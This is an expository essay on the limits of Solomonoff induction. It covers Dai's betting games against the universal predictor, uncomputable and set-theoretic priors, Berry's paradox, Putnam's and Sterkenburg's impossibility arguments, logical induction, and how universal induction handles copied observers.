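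Ebtekar gives an argument that he was right. Each symbol that appears had a probability of at most one half, so the predictor's probability for the first n symbols is at most 2^−n. But the 12-bit copying program keeps that probability at or above 2^−(n+12). The predictor's total loss therefore exceeds a coin-guesser's by at most 12 bits, even over the whole infinite sequence.

This limits how often the predictor can be confidently wrong. If it gives 60 per cent to the wrong symbol, it loses at least 1.32 bits, which is 0.32 more than a coin-guesser loses. It can do this at most 37 times, and it can give the wrong symbol 51 per cent or more at most 411 times. It makes infinitely many other mistakes, but in each of them it gives the wrong symbol less than 51 per cent.

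*Does Solomonoff always win* compares this with a game in which the players bet money at even odds and cannot go into debt. In that game, no computable human can finish with more than a fixed multiple of the predictor's money. Suppose the predictor bets on the likelier symbol, staking a fraction of its money equal to the difference between its two probabilities. With probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent, it stakes 2 per cent. If it loses, it keeps 98 per cent, which is twice the 49 per cent it gave to the symbol that appeared. In general, each round multiplies its money by twice the probability it gave to the symbol that appeared. On the contradicting sequence, it always keeps at least 2^−12 (1/4,096) of its money, because its stakes shrink as its probabilities approach one half.

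In Dai's game, a wrong call made with 50.001 per cent confidence loses as many points as one made with certainty. One commenter called the game unfair because it turns tiny errors into whole points. Another reasonably replied, in Dai's defence, that people sometimes have to choose an action and can't answer "I don't know".

Choosing at random partly solves the problem, because someone who sets the sequence can know the predictor's probabilities without knowing which choice it will make. Another commenter suggested giving a weight to every computable strategy, reducing the weights of strategies that do badly, and choosing one at random in each round in proportion to its weight. Hutter, replying to Ebtekar, said that games like this can't be played well without randomization. The usual guarantee is that the expected shortfall against the best strategy grows roughly as the square root of the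 number of rounds, so the total may grow forever but the shortfall per round tends to zero.

Such a player would lack one advantage of the universal predictor, which dominates every other member of Levin's class of semimeasures. *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now* asks whether the guessing game has a randomized strategy that is similarly unbeatable within its own class. The post's author spent about a week on the problem without solving it.

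### Bets on the next zero

Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case that didn't need an adversary cleverer than the predictor. On 12 June, Dai offered a game based on the busy beaver numbers.

The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of 1s that a Turing machine with n states can leave on its tape when it stops, having started on a blank tape. The number of states measures the size of the machine's rulebook, and machines that run forever are excluded. BB(1) is 1, BB(2) is 4 and BB(4) is 13, but BB(8) is far too large to write out in ordinary digits. The numbers eventually outgrow every function that a program can compute. A program that could calculate them all would also let us work out how long to wait before concluding that a machine will never stop, which would solve the halting problem.

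Dai's sequence consists of BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, each written as a run of that many 1s and followed by a 0. It starts with 10, then 11110, then thirteen 1s and a 0. The next run has BB(8) 1s. In every round, the player bets on the next symbol and receives one of these payoffs:

| Bet | If the next symbol is 1 | If the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| On 1 | 2^−100 | 2^−100 |
| On 0 | 0 | 1 |

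A bet on 1 always pays about 8 × 10^−31. A bet on 0 is better on average whenever the probability of a 0 is above 2^−100.

A human who knows how the sequence works might guess where the first few zeros fall. Dai argued that after that, she should always bet on 1. Once she has seen the run for BB(2^n), she would collect 1 by betting on 0 until the next zero comes, but BB(2^(n+1))/2^100 by betting on 1 throughout the next run. The second amount soon becomes enormous as n grows.

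The universal predictor also bets on 1 in most rounds, but it sometimes bets on 0. Suppose again that the run for BB(2^n) has just ended. Every program still in the mixture has printed the whole history, so the bits needed to describe it no longer count against any one of them. Dai calls this a sunk cost. One of these programs prints the history and then 1s forever. Another prints the history, then a run of 1s exactly twice as long as the last one, then a 0. If "twice as long" takes 10 extra bits, the second program has about a thousandth of the weight of the first. When the run reaches the doubled length, the predictor gives 0 a probability of very roughly one in a thousand, which is far above 2^−100, so it bets on 0.

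The same reasoning applies to twice the last run plus one, to three times its square plus four, and to far larger numbers that short formulas can specify. According to Dai, the predictor bets on 0 at every position that takes fewer than 100 bits to describe once the history is known. Constant overhead in the description length shifts this cutoff slightly but doesn't affect the argument.

All these bets on 0 lose when n is large, and each forfeits the 2^−100 that a bet on 1 would have paid. The next zero comes after a run of BB(2^(n+1)) 1s, and describing that number takes more and more additional bits as n grows, even given BB(2^n). Once it takes well over 100 bits, the predictor bets on 1 when the zero comes.

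The loss in any one run is small. There are fewer than 2^100 valid programs shorter than 100 bits, so they describe fewer than 2^100 positions, and the predictor loses less than 1. To estimate a minimum loss, suppose that the instruction "print a 0 after this many 1s" takes fewer than 20 bits and the number itself takes 80. Every position in the first 2^80 rounds then has a description of under 100 bits. The predictor bets on 0 in all of those rounds and loses 2^80 × 2^−100 = 2^−20, or about a millionth. It is about 1 behind the human after a million such runs and about 1,000 behind after a billion. The sequence has infinitely many runs, so if the predictor loses at least 2^−20 in each, its total loss has no limit.

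Dai sketched this argument but didn't prove it. It assumes that the predictor keeps placing the bets even after they have failed in many runs, which is doubtful. A program that predicts a 0 too early drops out of the mixture when a 1 appears there. For the losses to continue, other programs that make new early guesses must have enough weight to replace it. If the predictor learned that short descriptions never locate the next zero, its losses might add up to a finite total. The contradicting sequence doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is the safer proof that a predictor with nearly optimal log loss can fall behind without limit in a game.

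### Small errors on the wrong side of a threshold

Log loss depends on how far a predictor's probability is from the truth, but its choice of bet depends only on whether that probability is above or below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2^−100 and a 1 appears. If the predictor gave 0 a probability just above the threshold, its log loss is about 10^−30 bits, but it loses the bet. With a probability just below the threshold, it would have had almost the same log loss and won. In the contradicting sequence, the threshold is one half, and the predictor's probability is on the wrong side every time.

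The log-loss bound also compares the predictor only with rivals that state computable probabilities, and the human who always bets on 1 states none. If she claimed that 1 was certain, her log loss would become infinite at the next zero. If she gave 0 a constant probability of 2^−100, she would incur a small loss in every round of a run, and over BB(16) rounds the total would far exceed the length of a program for BB(16). She would forecast much worse than the predictor, but she wins at betting because she only has to choose which bet to place.

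This makes it less clear that the missing belief causes the problem. The randomized player described above weighs strategies instead of forecasts, so it gives the very short program "always bet on 1" some weight from the start, without any hypothesis about busy beavers. The universal predictor also has forecasts that never put a 0 too early, but it chooses each bet from an average that still gives weight to the ones that do. The problem could lie in the step from forecasts to actions, though Dai thought it lay in the beliefs as well.

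### Choosing a bet by proof

Dai described the human in the busy beaver game as having an uncomputable probability distribution. In round i, the probability the human assigns to a 1 equals the ith symbol of the sequence. This definition is precise and gives probability 1 to whatever happens, but she can't work out its value in most rounds. She can still prove that always betting on 1 pays more than always betting on 0.

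He had used a simpler example the day before. Someone assigns probability 1/BB(100) to the next symbol being 0, and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). The expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100). Nobody can work out this ratio in practice, but it is more than 1 because busy beaver numbers always increase. If the other bet pays at most 1, she should bet on 0.

Dai concluded that the log-loss theorem covers only people who state their probabilities in a form that someone can calculate. He saw no reason to forbid other forms of belief. He thought it fair to call 1/BB(100) a person's probability if she reasons with that expression and bets accordingly.

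Yudkowsky found this unclear. The mixture already contains every consistent computable assignment of probabilities, so he asked whether Dai wanted to add inconsistent ones. Demski suggested that Dai's distributions were better described as incompletely specified, since a reasoner could prove only some facts about them. He also found it hard to see how an agent would use them to act when the value of a payoff is unknown. Dai answered that the agent only has to prove that one choice has a higher expected value than another, without calculating either value.

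The method works only when the agent can prove that one option is better. Dai admitted that this would not always be possible, and that the agent would then need a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which he didn't have. A week later he noticed a resemblance to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Dai wanted a machine that could act on likely improvements as well as proven ones. A Gödel machine also starts from fixed axioms about its environment, and Dai didn't know how to state as an axiom that the environment probably has a short mathematical description.

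Demski defended the everyday use of such models in a blog post, *The Importance of Uncomputable Models* (2009). He argued that both people and computers can benefit from models with "holes", meaningful questions that no computation can settle. He didn't claim that people can think in ways that computers can't. In the busy beaver game, for example, the player has a model of the whole sequence that she can't use to find the next zero but can use to decide how to bet.

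### Are the games contrived?

Yudkowsky suspected that Dai's first game worked only because the environment was a superintelligent adversary that outclassed the predictor. He called such environments "devilish" and argued that a guarantee about forecasts should carry over to decisions in ordinary ones. He also trusted proofs about forecasting more than proofs about decisions, because forecasting is simpler.

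This has some support when the source is computable. Dai himself cited a paper by Hutter that proves a bound on the number of wrong guesses the universal predictor makes on such sources. If the expected number of mistakes is finite for someone who knows the true probabilities, it is also finite for the universal predictor. There is no such guarantee for uncomputable sources.

The busy beaver game has no adversary, since the sequence is the same whatever the predictor does. Dai expected people to object instead that the predictor's losses become too rare. It makes fewer than 2^100 bad bets in each run, but the lengths of the runs grow faster than any computable function, so the proportion of rounds it loses quickly approaches zero.

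He therefore suggested a sequence that grows more slowly. Each new number is the smallest one that takes more than 100 bits to describe, given all the earlier numbers. There are more 101-bit numbers than descriptions of up to 100 bits, so adding some 101-bit number to the previous term always gives a number hard enough to describe. Each term is therefore at most about 2^101 larger than the one before. By Dai's reasoning, the predictor would bet on 0 almost all the way through each run, because every smaller number has a short description. It would switch to 1 when the zero arrived.

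This version is less convincing. The rule that builds the sequence refers to what is hard for the predictor to describe, and its 100-bit limit matches the payoff of 2^−100, so it looks more like the contradicting sequence than like busy beavers. In a run of fewer than 2^100 rounds, always betting on 0 also wins more than always betting on 1, so the predictor might learn how often zeros come and bet on 0 throughout. Dai didn't work out which computable strategy would win.

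Even if every known example is contrived, Yudkowsky's reply still needs a reason to expect such environments to be rare. The universal prior can't provide one because it gives no weight to any uncomputable environment. *Does Solomonoff always win* argues that calling them rare requires a prior over all of mathematics, including the uncomputable parts. The post's author knew of no such prior, and Dai's opening argument in the 2009 exchange suggests that none can exist.

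## A device that decides every truth, and the smallest improbable number

When Dai described the alien box in 2005, he also looked for a prior that would allow for it. The universal prior excludes halting oracles because its hypotheses are ordinary programs, so the obvious fix is to allow more powerful hypotheses. Dai considered two ways of doing this and found that each excluded a new device.

### Stronger machines, stronger boxes

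The first repair runs the hypotheses on a machine with a built-in halting oracle. A short program can then use the oracle to print whether each ordinary program halts, so the halting sequence gets a positive weight. But the proof that no program solves the halting problem still works when every program can consult the same oracle, so no program with the oracle can work out which programs with the oracle halt. If the aliens come back with a box that can, the repaired prior gives it probability zero. Building that second box into the machine would leave the same problem with a third box, one that decides halting for programs that can consult the second.

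Logicians call this ladder the arithmetical hierarchy. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes each level as what a machine can compute with a halting oracle for the level below. The levels also correspond to the forms questions take. "Does this program halt?" asks whether there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. "Does this program halt on every input?" asks whether, for every input, there is such a number. The second question combines "for every" with "there is", and a halting oracle for ordinary programs can't settle it in general. Each further alternation between these two phrases leads to a higher level, and there is no highest level.

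Dai's second repair measures complexity by descriptions in the language of set theory, which can express nearly all of mathematics. Each description of an object adds n^−l to the object's weight, where n is the number of symbols in the alphabet and l is the length of the description. With 100 symbols, a ten-symbol description adds 10^−20. A description counts if it fits exactly one object, even if no program can compute that object. The halting sequence has a short description of this kind, and so does its counterpart at each level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so the repair doesn't have to proceed level by level.

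This measure gives probability zero to a device that decides whether any statement of set theory is true. This follows from a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Suppose every sentence of a language has a code number, and a formula True(n) in the same language holds for exactly the code numbers of true sentences. A technique of Kurt Gödel's then yields a sentence L that is true exactly when True(n) does not hold for L's own code number. The formula therefore fails for L if L is true and holds for L if L is false, which contradicts the assumption. So no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. A finite description of all the device's answers in set theory would provide such a definition, because "the device outputs 'true' for sentence n" could serve as True(n). The complete list of answers therefore has no such description, so Dai's measure gives it no weight.

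*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (Dai, 2012) applies the same argument to a proposal to base universal induction on second-order logic, whose sentences can generalize over properties as well as things. The proposal assigns probability zero to a device that decides every second-order sentence, although Dai thought people would give it a small positive probability.

A commenter wondered how such a prior would treat the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. Dai replied that the description should add weight to whichever digit is correct, even though nobody can tell which one is. He compared this with the practical problem of deciding whether to look for a fast method of solving a whole class of hard puzzles, even if no accepted axioms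 settle whether one exists. He suggested that whatever principle guides that decision might also guide the use of this prior.

### Whether the device makes sense

One reply to Dai was that the prior is right to give the device no weight, because the device is inconceivable. Suppose it correctly decides every claim about the universe and is also part of the universe. We can then ask it whether it will output "no" to this very question, and neither output would be correct. (Reflective oracles, which answer some questions at random, avoid this trap.)

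Dai answered that his device decides sentences of a second-order logic, which need not include any sentences about the device. Describing the universe that contains the device would take a richer language, so the device would be right about something simpler than that universe. This seems correct, because Tarski's theorem rules out a device that decides every sentence in a language that can describe the device's answers, but not one that decides arithmetic or any other fixed language without a word for the device.

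The commenter then suggested that second-order logic could describe the device after all, relative to some background set theory, as a device that outputs "true" when a sentence holds in every set. Dai found that the two devices disagree on the sentence "ST implies a contradiction", where ST is the axioms of the background theory. If ST is consistent, Dai's device outputs "false". On the usual view, the collection of all sets is too big to be a set, and nothing smaller satisfies ST. The sentence then holds trivially in every set, because ST fails in every set, so the commenter's device outputs "true".

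The commenter conceded that "true" would have to mean true in some particular model, a mathematical structure that the axioms describe, and doubted that a largest relevant model exists. Dai and the commenter both said that second-order set theory was beyond their expertise, and they did not pursue the matter. Dai still wanted either a method that gives a positive prior to a truth-deciding device for any formal language, or a principled reason for giving such devices a prior of zero. The commenter objected to "any formal language" because, for any collection of languages one can name, truth for all of them together cannot be defined in any of them.

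### The least number that a prior neglects

Dai opened the 2009 exchange with an argument that applies to every prior. It adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in under twenty words". That phrase has twelve words, so it seems to define the number in under twenty.

For any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, let x be the smallest number to which P assigns a probability below 1/3^^^3. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s. Such an x must exist because the probabilities sum to 1, so at most 3^^^3 numbers can have a probability of 1/3^^^3 or more.

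The definition of x takes one line, plus whatever it takes to define P. A prior that favours short descriptions should therefore give x a reasonable weight. Even if the whole description took 10,000 bits, halving the weight for each bit would leave 2^−10,000, which is vastly more than 1/3^^^3. But we chose x so that P gives it less than 1/3^^^3. So P doesn't properly reward short descriptions, and the same argument applies to any distribution.

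Commenters on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* objected that universal induction wouldn't count this as a description, because it can't be used to compute x. They are right if P is the universal prior, because no program can use the definition, so x deserves no more weight by the theory's own standard. If P is computable, a short program can find such a number, and P fails as a universal prior, but nobody expected a computable P to succeed.

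Dai replied that the standard is wrong. He asked how anyone could be so sure that physics isn't uncomputable in a way that would let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us. One commenter answered that we should then redefine "computable" to include the device's outputs, but this repeats the first repair, and the new prior has a new neglected number. Another pointed out that x has a long description if P does. That answers the objection only for priors too long for anyone to write down, since the definition of P would need roughly as many bits as 3^^^3 has binary digits.

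The threshold can be less extreme than 1/3^^^3. With 2^−1,000, x has at most about a thousand binary digits, and a device could print it on a single page. As with the sheet of omega's digits, believing in the device wouldn't help anyone forecast the digits on the page. Berry's argument therefore doesn't increase the predictor's possible loss, though it has the strength of applying to every prior anyone might propose.

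Demski first suspected that x was ill-defined. In Tarski's solution to the paradoxes, languages form a hierarchy in which each can define truth for those below it, and Demski thought that x refers to all the levels together. Dai answered that for any particular P, x belongs at most one level above P. Talking about all well-defined priors at once might cause trouble, but if someone proposes a particular prior, we can still identify the number to which it assigns too little probability.

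Dai's set-theoretic measure shows how a prior can avoid the problem raised by the argument. It is constructed to give a large weight to every number with a short set-theoretic description. If set theory could define the measure, x would have such a description, and the measure would give x more than 1/3^^^3. So set theory can't define the measure. The universal prior avoids the problem in the same way, because it gives weight to every description that a program can use, and no program can compute it. A prior can give a large weight to everything with a short description in a language only if the prior itself has no short description in that language.

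### A rival that the prior cannot match

Demski's second objection was that description length need not be the only thing that determines a prior probability, and that Dai's paradox doesn't prove that other factors matter. He found this objection plausible but perhaps not the best available. He also asked whether the argument would still work if a prior only had to dominate its rivals.

Dai answered by constructing a rival, P', from any given P. For each n, let x_n be the first object, in alphabetical order, to which P gives less than 1/3^^^n. P' gives x_n a probability of 1/3^n and shares out the rest in proportion to P. The shares 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on add up to one half, which leaves the other half for everything else. (If one object is first for several values of n, it can take all of their shares.)

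For n = 2, the threshold 3^^^2 is 7,625,597,484,987. P' gives x_2 a probability of at least 1/9, and P gives it less than one in 7.6 trillion, which is less than about a trillionth of what P' gives it. For n = 3, P' gives x_3 at least 1/27, and P gives it less than 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a power tower of trillions of 3s. The ratio of P's probability to that of P' shrinks towards zero as n grows, so P does not dominate P'.

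This version doesn't assume anything about simplicity, so it answers Demski's objection. Yudkowsky's defence still holds, because P' is uncomputable when P is the universal prior. But the construction does rule out a prior that dominates every distribution anyone can define.

### Putnam's proof and Sterkenburg's extension

Philosophers had run into a similar conflict decades earlier. Rudolf Carnap hoped to find formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and in 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no such rules could be universal. Sterkenburg reduces Putnam's argument to a conflict between two conditions, that a prediction method should eventually predict every computable pattern and that it should itself be computable.

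No computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any such method, a program can compute the method's prediction at each step and output something different, as Dai's hypercomputer did to the universal predictor. The program's output is a computable pattern that the method never learns.

Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of a symbol from how often it has appeared, is a simple example. It starts by giving both symbols a probability of 1/2. If the program always prints 0 when the symbols are tied, it prints 0 first. The rule then gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so the program prints 1. The symbols are tied again, so the program prints 0, the rule gives 0 a probability of 3/5, and the program prints 1. The result is 010101…, a simple alternating pattern, yet Laplace's rule loses at least one bit on every symbol. We could add a hypothesis about alternating symbols to the rule,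 but the improved rule would have its own contradicting sequence.

Sterkenburg presents the theory of Solomonoff and Levin as an attempt to escape this argument, and compares it with an escape that works for functions. Suppose a program could list every computable function that always returns a number. We could then define a function that takes the nth function's value at n and adds 1. This function would be computable and would differ from every function on the list, so no such program can exist. The difficulty disappears if functions may fail to return anything, because adding 1 to a missing value gives another missing value. Levin's semimeasures, which may lose probability when programs stop producing output, play the same role for predictions, and their class contains a member that dominates all the others.

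The escape fails at the last step, because a prediction is a ratio of two probabilities. Suppose some program could approach the universal predictor's forecasts steadily from below. A second program could then try longer and longer runs of 1s, using the first program to compute rising estimates of the probability that another 1 comes next, until one estimate passes one half. This must happen, since "all 1s" is a computable pattern that the predictor learns. The estimates never fall, so the true forecast at that point is also above one half. The second program prints a 0 there, returns to 1s until another estimate passes one half, prints another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives more than one half to the wrong symbol infinitely often. This contradicts the theorem that the predictor converges on every computable sequence, so the first program can't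 exist.

Leike and Hutter had proved the same result earlier in a different way. They used a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, yet the predictor's probability for the repetition does not converge to 1, which the log-loss bound doesn't rule out.

They also worked out how far several versions of the universal prior are from being computable. An algorithm can approach some of them only in the limit, and anything beyond that requires a halting oracle.

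| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Prediction of what follows |
|---|---|---|
| The universal prior M | Estimates rise and never overshoot | Estimates settle in the limit |
| M, rescaled at each step to replace lost probability | Estimates settle in the limit | Estimates settle in the limit |
| M without the programs that fall silent | Needs a halting oracle | Needs a halting oracle |

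Leike and Hutter proved the result in the last row for specially chosen universal machines. For those machines, removing the silent programs makes the computation harder, though it would otherwise be the most natural way to deal with lost probability. AIXI is even harder to compute. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the agent as usually defined can't be approximated even in the limit, but a version whose expected reward may fall slightly short of the best can be.

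Sterkenburg then asks whether we could accept all methods that an algorithm can approach in the limit and find a universal one among them. Putnam's argument rules this out if we give the contradicting program a halting oracle. The program can then compute the forecasts of any such method and print a sequence that contradicts them, even though the class was supposed to cover that sequence. If we widen the class again, to methods that a machine with the oracle can approach from below, the second proof rules out a universal method. The two proofs alternate all the way up the arithmetical hierarchy. Dai found that each prior excludes a device from a higher level. Moving to a higher level doesn't help because, as Sterkenburg shows, a method that learns everything at one level can't belong to that level.

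A method that works in the limit is also less practical than it sounds. To make a forecast today, we have to decide when to stop refining the estimate. If a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable method, and Putnam's argument defeats it. If no program can make it, we can't carry out the method.

Neth (2022) raises a further problem in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Defenders say the choice of universal machine matters little because disagreements between the resulting predictors fade as data accumulate. They answer the objection that Solomonoff prediction is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. But different computable approximations don't always come to agree, so a defender can't rely on both replies.

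### Probabilities for sentences

Dai's method of betting by proof needed a theory of uncertainty about mathematics. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed one in *Logical Induction* (2016). They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. Their algorithm is computable and gives probabilities to sentences instead of strings of data.

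Ordinary probability theory does not allow doubt about mathematics. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Every theorem of arithmetic follows from the axioms, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. A slow process proves theorems day by day, while programs called traders buy and sell shares at the current prices. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader risks only a fixed sum but gains 50 cents a day without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from a limited risk.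 Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market can meet this condition.

The condition forces prices to reflect patterns before the proofs are found. If a fast program generates sentences that are all provable, then for large n the nth sentence has a price close to 1 by day n, even if its proof is far too long for anyone to have found by then. Likewise, if a fast program generates computer programs that all halt, the claim that the nth one halts has a price close to 1 by day n. If the generated programs never halt, the market at least comes to put a low price on the claim that they halt within a given, very long time.

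Prices converge to 1 for theorems, to 0 for sentences the axioms refute, and to a value strictly between the two for sentences the axioms leave open. The price of an open sentence can't converge to 0, because a trader with one dollar could then exploit it. The trader would buy a share for 50 cents when the price falls below 1/2, another for 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on, never spending more than the dollar. The number of shares would grow forever, and each might be worth a dollar, since the axioms never refute the sentence. An open sentence's limiting price is at least C·2^−k, where C is a constant and k is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence.

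That program only has to print the sentence, not compute anything it describes, so the sentence can describe Dai's box. We can add a symbol for the box's answers to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms of arithmetic. "The box outputs 'halts' for exactly the programs that halt" is then a single sentence, and the axioms can't refute it because none of them involves the new symbol. Its limiting probability is therefore positive. As N grows, the probability that the box is right about the first N programs levels off above zero, as Dai thought it would for a human, while the universal predictor's probability tends to zero.

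The same reasoning covers a device that decides every sentence of arithmetic. No single arithmetical formula defines what it does, but a program can generate an endless list of conditions, one for each sentence S, of the form "the device outputs 'true' for S exactly if S." These conditions are consistent with the axioms, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditions on any such list get a positive probability of all being true together. If we extend the list to sentences about the device itself, Tarski's sentence L makes it inconsistent, and the probability is zero. So for this kind of reasoner, the zero has the sort of principled explanation that Dai asked for.

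Berry's number causes no contradiction either. Let c be the number that a device prints, and consider the sentence "c is the smallest number n for which the limiting probability of c = n is below 1/3^^^3". The sentence is short, so it has a positive probability, presumably well above 1/3^^^3. If the axioms proved which number fits this description, the claim that c equals that number would be at least as probable as the sentence, and the number would no longer fit. So the axioms can't prove which number fits, and the inductor can give the sentence a much higher probability than the claim that c equals that number.

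### The limit compared with the universal prior

To use an inductor for prediction, we can add a new symbol for each bit of data and take the limiting probability that the bits spell out a given string. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution dominates the universal prior, but not vice versa. In the 2009 exchange, Demski took Yudkowsky's defence to imply that no prior with computable approximations could do this. That implication does not hold if the approximations only need to converge in the limit.

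One example uses completions of Peano arithmetic, which decide every arithmetical sentence without contradiction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) also explains that the limiting distribution gives positive probability to sequences that encode completions. The universal prior gives them none, because otherwise a universal machine fed coin flips would produce a completion with positive probability, which is impossible.

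Beating the universal prior in this sense is fairly easy. A mixture that gives half its weight to M and half to the halting sequence strictly dominates M, and a program can approximate the mixture in the limit by marking every program as "never halts" until that program halts. Logical induction adds a connection with proof, because the same prices that predict data are also consistent with every theorem. An earlier post, *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior*, made a similar comparison for a prior over sentences based on Demski's work.

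The limit still gives probability zero to the complete list of arithmetical truths, even though it gives positive probability to the claim that a device produces that list. A program can approximate the limiting distribution, so a machine with a halting oracle can compute it. If one infinite sequence had positive probability, the machine could compute that sequence too, because after enough bits the other continuations would have so little probability that the next bit would always be the more probable one. But everything such a machine can compute is definable in arithmetic, and by Tarski's theorem the complete list of arithmetical truths is not. The machine can also output a sequence that contradicts every forecast made from the limit, so Sterkenburg's conflict applies here as well.

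The inductor's concept of "halts" is also less definite than a person's. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that a program searching it for a contradiction will never stop, so the inductor's probability that the program stops converges to a value above zero. The inductor does learn to assign a low probability to a contradiction in proofs of any length that a program can specify in advance.

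Most of these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we could ruin all of a logical inductor's prices on the 23rd day and it would still be a logical inductor. They describe the algorithm as impractical, with poor bounds on how quickly it converges and no way to choose what to think about. Kosoy (2017), in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, argues that the principles of logical induction don't depend on sentences and theories, and proposes a more abstract version that extends beyond logic.

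## An observer who is copied

If physics is computable, some program simulates a world in which a machine scans a person and builds exact duplicates of her, and the universal predictor gives that program a positive weight. But someone who wakes up in such a world may know every fact about it and still not know which duplicate she is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is.

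### One stream, complete from the start

The universal predictor receives one string of bits, starting with the first, and predicts the next bit. Its hypotheses are about how the string continues. "This is the third duplicate's string" isn't a hypothesis about how the string continues, so the predictor can't represent it or give it a probability. If two duplicates have the same past, the predictor makes the same forecast for both.

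The predictor can't state "today is Tuesday" either. It usually doesn't need to, because it has every bit since the first and can tell the time by counting them. This becomes a problem when part of the record is missing, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a volunteer to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel the same. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Some philosophers answer one half, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake up. Others answer one third, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

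Suppose Beauty is a universal predictor. If she still has Monday's bits on Tuesday, she knows what day it is. If the researchers delete them, she has the same string on Tuesday as she had on Monday, and she treats it as complete because the theory has no rule for a string with a piece missing. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) explicitly assumes that an observer's experience is a single, complete binary sequence that grows with time. Hutter knows that people forget things, and suggests recording their nerve signals from birth or allowing for uncertain memories. Recording would restore Monday's bits but leave open how Beauty should predict without them.

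### A world and an address

The programs can still encode an observer's location. One way for a program to print an observer's experiences is to simulate a whole world and then pick out her experiences. The part that picks them out is called the address. The predictor has no separate hypothesis about who it is, but its forecast depends on the weight of each address.

Hutter explains why the address has to count towards a theory's length. If we write the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), the sequence contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. A very short program prints this sequence, so in a sense the program is a perfect theory of everything. But it predicts nothing without the address of our universe in the sequence, which takes about as many bits to write as the universe itself. Ordinary physics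 needs a longer program but a far shorter address. Hutter's rule is to choose the program and address with the smallest total length. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) later adopted the rule under the name "Hutter Observer Localization".

By Hutter's rough estimate, a program that simulates known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits. Picking the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed takes about 75 bits. Picking Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person from seven billion takes another 33. That makes 111 bits, not counting the instructions for reading experiences out of a brain. So placing observers at a random location in a huge universe adds very little to a theory's length.

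The address matters much more when observers with the same past are about to see different things. Suppose a world contains four such observers, one about to see red and three about to see blue. If every address is two bits long, each observer has a quarter of the weight, so the predictor gives blue a probability of 3/4.

Now suppose the red observer's address is the single bit 0, and the blue observers have the addresses 100, 101 and 110. The program for the world is the same for all four, so its length cancels out. The red observer's address has weight 1/2 and each blue observer's address has weight 1/8, so the four weights add up to 7/8. The probability of red is therefore (1/2)/(7/8) = 4/7, and the probability of blue is 3/7. Red is now the more probable colour, although three of the four observers are about to see blue.

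Many people think that exact copies deserve equal credence. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, calls this a principle of indifference among subjectively indistinguishable observers. Universal induction has no such principle. It treats copies equally if their addresses are equally long, which depends on the choice of universal machine. Before the colours appear, none of the four observers could tell from her experience whether her address is short.

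Repetition can correct an odd set of addresses. Suppose that every observer splits into four again after each colour, with one copy seeing red and three seeing blue, and that they all remember the earlier colours. After many rounds, most observers, counted one by one, remember seeing blue about three quarters of the time. For a record like that, the unequal addresses take an average of 2.5 bits per round and the equal ones take 2. After 20 rounds the equal addresses have gained 10 bits, or a factor of about 1,000. Unless the equal addresses were very hard to specify, most observers will come to expect blue with a probability near 3/4. An observer who remembers red more than half the time will learn to favour the unequal addresses. An observer who splits only once has no such record, so the choice of machine can determine which colour she expects.

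### The theory that takes the weights seriously

Under UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), these weights are the right measure of who one is likely to be. The theory gives each moment of experience the weight that the universal prior gives its description.

It grew out of Wei Dai's posts to the mailing list where he later told the story of the alien box. Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, compared several ways of spreading probability over "observer-instants". One method gives each instant the full weight of its world, so simple worlds with vast numbers of observers dominate. Another divides a world's weight equally among its instants. Neither method works if a world has infinitely many instants. Dai proposed applying the universal prior directly to a string that describes the instant, without first weighting worlds. This also depends less on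 exactly what counts as an observer.

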